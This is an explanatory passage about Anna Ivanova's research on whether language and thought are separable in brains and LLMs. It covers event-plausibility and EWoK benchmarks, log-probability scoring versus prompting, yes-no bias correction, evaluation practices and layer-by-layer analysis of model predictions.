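Lupyan et al. don't dispute that the brain has a specialized language network. They think language processing becomes separate as people grow expert at it, but can still shape the rest of the mind. Vision is separate from language too, yet hearing a word can help people see an object they would otherwise miss. They accept that an LLM probably uses different mechanisms for verb agreement and for medical diagnosis, but say it would be a mistake to conclude that its ability to diagnose patients is independent of language.

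Ivanova could agree with much of this. In her 2019 essay for Nautilus, she described deaf children whose hearing families don't sign. Without early access to language, many fall behind in maths and have trouble imagining what other people think. But adults who lose language after a stroke can often still do both. The Soviet composer Vissarion Shebalin kept writing music after a stroke left him with severe aphasia. She concluded that language is like scaffolding, which builders need during construction but can later take away. The 2024 paper also says that language can help both children and models acquire other abilities.

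Part of the dispute is over what "independent of language" means. Someone who learned chess from a book might still be able to play after losing the ability to read. They needed language to learn the game but no longer need it to play. Ivanova's brain evidence is about whether adults need language to think, while much of the evidence from Lupyan et al. is about how people learn to think.

But they also have evidence from adults. Some people with aphasia do poorly on non-verbal reasoning tests or have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Similarly, in the study Ivanova led with Yael Benn, some people with severe word-finding problems struggled to pick out yellow things. Healthy adults also find it harder to learn rules when another task keeps them from using words.

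One possible reply is that strokes often damage more than the language network. Another is that the experiments with healthy adults show that people use words for these tasks, not that they need them, much as the language network was "recruited but not required" for pictures of events. The second reply is reasonable, but it implies that language still helps adults think, which the scaffolding metaphor leaves out.

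Lupyan et al. propose comparing AI systems trained on language with systems trained only on other data. They predict that the systems without language would struggle with analogies and with sophisticated reasoning about other minds. This would be a good test of how much can be learned from language, but Ivanova could accept their prediction without giving up her own view. To better distinguish the two views, researchers could disable the parts of a trained model that handle grammar and see whether it can still reason about problems that don't come in words. On Multiverses, Ivanova compared switching off parts of a model to studying people with aphasia, which is a natural experiment.

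### Inner speech and AI

Lupyan et al. also point out that many LLMs do better on a task when they write out their reasoning first, which the authors compare to inner speech. This is hard to reconcile with a strict separation of language and thought, because language seems to be part of how these models solve the problem, as well as how they report the answer.

Ivanova is also interested in inner speech. On Multiverses, she distinguished between thought in the broad sense, which covers any cognition, such as solving a maths problem, and thought in the narrow sense, which is what goes through your mind when you lie in bed planning tomorrow. Most of her brain evidence is about the broad sense. The narrow sense is harder to study because there is no task to give people, and people also have the strongest intuitions about it. Some say they think in words nearly all the time, and others say they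 never do. Her untested "pet theory" is that many philosophers are strongly verbal thinkers who assume that everyone else is too.

She would like to scan both groups while their minds wander and see whether the language network is more active in the verbal thinkers. She is cautious about relying on what people say, because they often explain their decisions afterwards in ways that don't match how they made them.

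These differences are almost invisible from outside. People with aphantasia, who can't form mental images, get by so well that the condition only got its name in 2015. The podcast's host suggested that AI systems might likewise resemble us outwardly but work very differently inside. Ivanova agreed and said this was already happening, citing models that solved a well-known puzzle but produced nonsense when someone changed it slightly. She returned to the subject in her 2026 TEDx talk, which according to her post on X covers how much people's inner thought varies and what this implies for "understanding AI cognition".

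She doesn't appear to have taken a public position on AI safety, risk or governance. When the host mentioned warnings of doom, she said only that researchers should use good methods, avoid chasing hype, and be realistic about models' strengths and limitations.

### Understanding as export

Separating language from thought raises the question of how the two work together when someone understands a sentence. Ivanova's later position builds on a 2024 review in which she, Fedorenko and Regev call the language network a "natural kind", meaning a real division in the brain rather than a convenient label. On their account, the network handles language at every level, from parts of words to whole sentences, but little else. If that is right, much of what we understand from a story must depend on other parts of the brain.

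*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026), which Ivanova co-wrote and the team first released in 2025, proposes that the language network achieves only shallow understanding. The network works out how the words fit together and builds a rough representation of their meaning, based on how people use language. For deep understanding, the brain has to export this information to systems that can build a model of what the sentence describes. One example is a man who transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another. You can follow the sentence without deciding whether he scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the pieces together. If you picture how he did it, you have probably gone beyond the language network.

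They give several reasons to think that the network's own understanding is shallow. It can handle only short stretches of text, and people with severe damage to it can still reason about the world. It also responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network can respond equally strongly to two sentences while representing them differently. The way people use words also reflects some knowledge of what is plausible, so a network that learns from those patterns should learn some of it.

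The best evidence for export comes from studies of how people reason about other people's minds. An area near the back of the right temporal lobe responds when people read about what a character believes, even when they aren't asked about it. It also responds to silent films that prompt viewers to think about characters' beliefs, so it isn't specific to language. The evidence for other systems is weaker. Areas involved in physical reasoning respond when people solve verbal problems about objects, and early evidence suggests that navigation areas respond to descriptions of places. Nobody knows whether the brain's face area responds to written descriptions of faces.

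Casto and colleagues acknowledge that strong evidence covers "very few systems" and that some studies have found no export. They say future studies should locate each area separately in every participant and should preferably show that language raises its activity above the resting level. It is also unclear whether the language network sends information only to the relevant system or to all of them.

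More basically, researchers have no agreed way to measure how deeply someone has understood a sentence. Without such a measure, they can show that a brain area responds to a story but not that the response improved the reader's understanding. The authors themselves say they would need one to prove the hypothesis wrong.

The hypothesis also changes how Ivanova and her co-authors use LLMs. They treat early models such as GPT-2 as examples of shallow understanding, and suggest studying larger ones to learn how export might work. They cite evidence that models trained only on text can develop separate parts for language and for other abilities, somewhat as the brain does. This evidence supports the 2024 paper's idea of emergent modularity, and means engineers may not need to build the modules in.

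But the authors concede that the boundary between formal and functional competence is "somewhat elusive", especially for meaning. The 2024 paper counts the meanings of words and their combinations as formal, and general knowledge of concepts as functional. In practice the two are hard to separate. You could reject "the laptop bought the teacher" either because "buy" needs a living subject, which is arguably part of knowing the word, or because you know that laptops can't buy things.

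## Her tests of what language models know

Ivanova and Carina Kauf led a study of how much language models learn about ordinary events just by predicting words. Instead of asking the models questions, *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probability each model gave to a sentence, such as "The teacher bought the laptop", with the probability it gave to the reversed version, "The laptop bought the teacher".

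### Impossible and unlikely events

A model that predicts the next word gives a probability to every word that could come next. To score a whole sentence, researchers take the logarithm of each word's probability, given the words before it, and add these up:

log P(sentence) = log P(*w*₁) + log P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) + … + log P(*wₙ* | *w*₁ … *wₙ*₋₁)

If "The teacher bought the laptop" gets a higher total than "The laptop bought the teacher", the model gets the pair right. Guessing would get 50 per cent of pairs right. Linguists call two sentences that differ in only one respect a minimal pair. Both sentences here contain the same words, so the model has to use word order and can't succeed just because one sentence has more common words.

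The same comparison can be made with "The fox chased the rabbit" and "The rabbit chased the fox", but the reversed event is only unlikely, whereas a laptop buying something is impossible. The study's own example of an unlikely event is a boy tutoring his nanny.

The researchers used 1,215 pairs in all, counting active and passive versions separately. Their main comparison was between 128 pairs with an impossible event and 129 in which the reversed event was usually unlikely rather than impossible.

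| | Possible or impossible? | Likely or unlikely? |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |

One explanation for the gap is that the verb "buy" needs a living subject, and writers almost never break that rule. Text is a worse guide to what is likely than to what is possible, because people tend to write about what is unusual, and a rabbit chasing a fox is more newsworthy than the reverse.

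The gap might also have arisen because the impossible events all involved a person and an object, whereas the unlikely ones involved two living beings, which are easier to mix up. Kauf and her co-authors tested this with pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where the unlikely event also involves an object. The models averaged 89 per cent on these pairs, between their averages of 96 for the impossible events and 78 for the unlikely ones. Mixing up the participants may therefore explain part of the gap, but not all.

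The comparison between people and models slightly favors people. The team recruited 966 people and kept 658, in part by excluding those who didn't rate the possible events clearly above the impossible ones. The perfect human score on those pairs therefore partly results from this filter. Each human score also averages at least 18 people's ratings, which hides individual mistakes. Some of the models' errors were reasonable, since people also disagreed with the official answer about whether an orderly is more likely to assist a dentist or the reverse. But others were unreasonable, and only one of the five models gave a higher probability to a lion chasing a tour guide than to the guide chasing the lion.

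The models' scores also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers replaced sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" with "The instructor purchased the computer", people's ratings hardly changed (a correlation of 0.90 across such pairs), but the models' scores correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56. A sentence's probability depends on both how common its words are and how plausible the event is, so it is only useful for comparing closely matched sentences.

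### Elements of World Knowledge

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Ivanova's postdoc, extends this approach beyond events. It covers 11 domains: three social (interactions, properties and relations), three physical (interactions, dynamics and relations), two material (dynamics and properties), agent properties, quantities, and spatial relations.

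Each item has two contexts and two targets. If Chao is making Yan's job easier, then "Chao is helping Yan" is plausible and "Chao is hindering Yan" is not. If Chao is making the job harder, it's the other way round. A model should give the first target a higher probability after the first context than after the second:

log P(target₁ | context₁) > log P(target₁ | context₂)

The second target should show the opposite pattern. Because each comparison uses the same target twice, the target's length and word frequency cancel out. Researchers can also make new versions of the test by changing the names, objects and places.

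The 2024 preprint *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* tested 20 open models on 4,374 items. People scored about 95 per cent, and the best model, Falcon-40B-Instruct, scored about 80. Models scored higher on social knowledge than on physical and spatial knowledge.

Ivanova and her co-authors name two confounds, sentence length and word co-occurrence, that could help explain why models do better on social items than on spatial ones. "Easier" probably appears near "helping" more often than near "hindering", so a model could get the Chao and Yan item right by association. Association is much less help in working out that a piano in front of you will be on your right after you turn left, because "left" and "right" appear near such similar words. Spatial items may also need more words to set the scene. The ranking of domains may therefore partly reflect where shortcuts work rather than how much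 models learn from text about each domain. Even so, if models do badly where shortcuts fail, that is evidence about what they had learned.

These scores are now out of date. The largest model in the event study had 30 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training), and the largest in the EWoK preprint had 70 billion. The newest EWoK results are in *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), which turned part of the benchmark into yes–no questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 66 per cent before instruction training and 75 per cent after it. There don't appear to be published EWoK scores for the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether they still do worse on spatial relations than on social ones. Developers of closed models often withhold log probabilities, which makes Ivanova's preferred method hard to use on those models.

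### Measuring probabilities or asking questions

Why not simply ask the model which event is more plausible? Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared the two methods on three models with 7 billion parameters each, before and after training to follow instructions. These are some of the results for one of them, Mistral, on the harder pairs, such as the nanny and the boy:

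| Method | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 82% | 73% |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 63% | 84% |
| Rating each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% |
| "Is this sentence plausible?" (guessing gives 25%) | 14% | 46% |

The last question alone would have suggested that Mistral had little knowledge of events. The other two models, Falcon and MPT, did no better than chance with any of the main prompts, although their log probabilities showed substantial knowledge. A model may have the relevant knowledge but still answer wrongly because it misinterprets the instructions or doesn't put its answer in the right format.

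Still, the highest score in the table came from a prompt, so the results support log probabilities as the more consistent method for small models, but not as the best one in every case. Kauf and her co-authors acknowledge that a prompt designed for a particular model might do better, and that larger models might close the gap with people. Log probabilities can also reveal knowledge that a model doesn't use in its answers, but someone who relies on those answers needs prompts to test how good they are.

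The results also depend on which words researchers score. In another experiment, the models read "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", either after a sentence about her canary costume or after one that described her only as cute. The costume should make the sentence more probable. The models passed this test at least 90 per cent of the time when the researchers scored only the word "beak", but 76 to 84 per cent of the time when they scored the whole sentence. Even without the costume, "beak" makes a yellow tail more probable, so scoring the whole sentence partly hides how improbable "beak" was.

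Models such as BERT need a different calculation because they learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The usual method hid one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and added up the log probabilities. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that this inflates the scores of rare words. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and "so" is easy to guess when the other two pieces are visible. They proposed also hiding the later pieces of the same word. On a standard grammar test, this raised the scores of four models by only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points. The event study used this correction, which matters more there because BERT splits about a fifth of the words in the event sentences.

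### Do models know which sentences are grammatical?

A dispute about grammar also centred on the choice of method. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked several models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. They concluded that the models failed to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and were biased towards answering "yes".

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues reanalysed the test in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). Their co-authors included Ivanova and Gary Lupyan, who disagrees with her about how far language and thought can be separated. The team paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models were now right all or nearly all the time, except on sentences with one clause nested inside another,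 where people also scored below chance (47 per cent).

That result alone isn't conclusive, because the people in the original study had judged single sentences, which is harder than choosing the better of two. But Hu and colleagues also repeated the original task, in which Dentella's group had let the models answer freely while people had to press one of two keys. When Hu's team gave the models the same two options as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of the four models they tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, while the two older models stayed near chance.

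Some of the official answers were also debatable. Dentella's group counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 per cent of participants accepted it. An independent review, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), agrees that the original negative results need strong qualification. Those results show only that some older models were bad at *stating* whether a sentence is grammatical, which many fluent speakers also find hard.

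### Correcting a bias towards one answer

Bias towards one answer is a problem in other tests. Bhatt and Ivanova measured it in 12 open models, using sets of questions in which each answer was correct equally often. On yes–no questions, the models tended to answer "no". Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to about 91 per cent of a set of simple reading questions, such as whether Julie is in the bedroom after she has travelled to the park.

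Their correction uses about 100 questions with known answers, half of them "yes" and half "no". They work out the average log probability of each answer and subtract it from that answer's score on every new question:

corrected score for "yes" = log P("yes") − average log P("yes")

They do the same for "no" and take the higher score. This raised Llama's accuracy on the reading questions from 59 to 88 per cent, so most of its errors had come from the bias. On EWoK, its accuracy rose only from 66 to about 72 per cent, which suggests that the bias caused a smaller share of its errors there. The instruction-trained version's accuracy hardly changed.

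The correction must be recalculated for each test. A correction from one model worked well on another in only about 10 per cent of cases, and corrections transferred between prompts about as rarely. The correction also requires log probabilities, so it doesn't work directly on most closed models.

Newer models still have this problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a study from outside Ivanova's lab, tested ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas, varying whether agreeing meant saying "yes" or "no" and which option came first. Biases of this kind were widespread but differed from model to model. Because the questions were about values, the study doesn't show how much the same biases affect tests of knowledge.

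### What a score can show

Ivanova turned this experience into 14 recommendations for other researchers in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023), published in 2025 as *How to evaluate the cognitive abilities of LLMs*. Many of them are about how a model could get the right answer without having the ability the researcher wants to test.

Her main example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In one question, a trophy won't go into a suitcase because "it's too small", and the model has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. By 2020, models scored over 90 per cent. But more than a tenth of the questions had simple shortcuts. In a sentence about a racecar and a school bus, for example, "fast" goes with "racecar" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Other researchers later deleted the part of each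 sentence needed to answer the question, and models still beat chance. The original questions are now widely available online, so a model may also have memorized the answers.

Ivanova therefore recommends new questions, control conditions that remove the information a model should need, and several different tests of the same ability. She also recommends testing people on the same questions under the same conditions, though her own work doesn't always do this. In the comparison of log probabilities and prompts, people could remember their earlier ratings, while the models saw each sentence separately, as the paper acknowledges.

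A high score on a well-controlled test is good evidence that a model can make the distinction being tested, at least for that kind of sentence, but it doesn't show that the model does so the way people do. A low score is harder to interpret because the prompt, a response bias or an ambiguous question could have caused it. A model that correctly rates a sentence about a laptop buying something as implausible may still make that kind of mistake in a long story.

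Ivanova also considers whether researchers should stop running such tests on closed models, since nobody outside the company can check the training data or be sure the same model will be available next year. She suggests using open models for basic science and testing closed ones for practical questions, such as how safe they are and which tasks they can do reliably. This is sensible, but the basic science may then lag behind what the best models can do.

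### Looking inside the models

Two models can get the same answer in different ways, so Ivanova also studies their internal processing. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, each updating its representation of the text. In the event study, Kauf and Ivanova found that a simple classifier could tell plausible from implausible sentences using the representations in the middle and late layers.

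*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) examines how a prediction develops from layer to layer in four open models. It uses TunedLens, a tool that translates a layer's representation into the next word the model would predict if it stopped there. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75 per cent of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of its final predictions. About 80 per cent of these early predictions changed by the last layer. The paper calls this pattern "guess-then-refine". When the model has little information about the context, a common word is the most likely to be right.

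Harder predictions took more layers. Words like "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. Later tokens in an answer are easier to predict once the model has produced the first. When a factual answer had three tokens, as "New York City" might, Pythia needed about 27 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third.

On multiple-choice questions, the models brought the valid options (A, B, C and D) to the top of their predictions in roughly the first half of their layers and settled on one of them later. The best evidence for these two stages comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on TunedLens. The researchers took a model's internal state while it was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered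 with a letter if they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it at a late one.

The evidence for early guessing is less direct, because TunedLens is a trained model and might favour common words. The team retrained it so that the most common token had a thousandth of its usual influence, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes it less likely that TunedLens created the pattern, but it doesn't show that the model uses these early guesses. They may only be the result of translating a half-finished representation into words.

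Other researchers think the later layers contribute less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) concludes that current LLMs underuse the second half of their layers, and *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that most layers do similar work and that the benefit comes from averaging over them. Small refinements could fit either account. But if most layers do much the same thing, a word that takes 20 layers may not need 20 different steps. Gupta and colleagues studied four models dating from 2019 to 2024, none of which was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, and they suggest studying newer reasoning models next.
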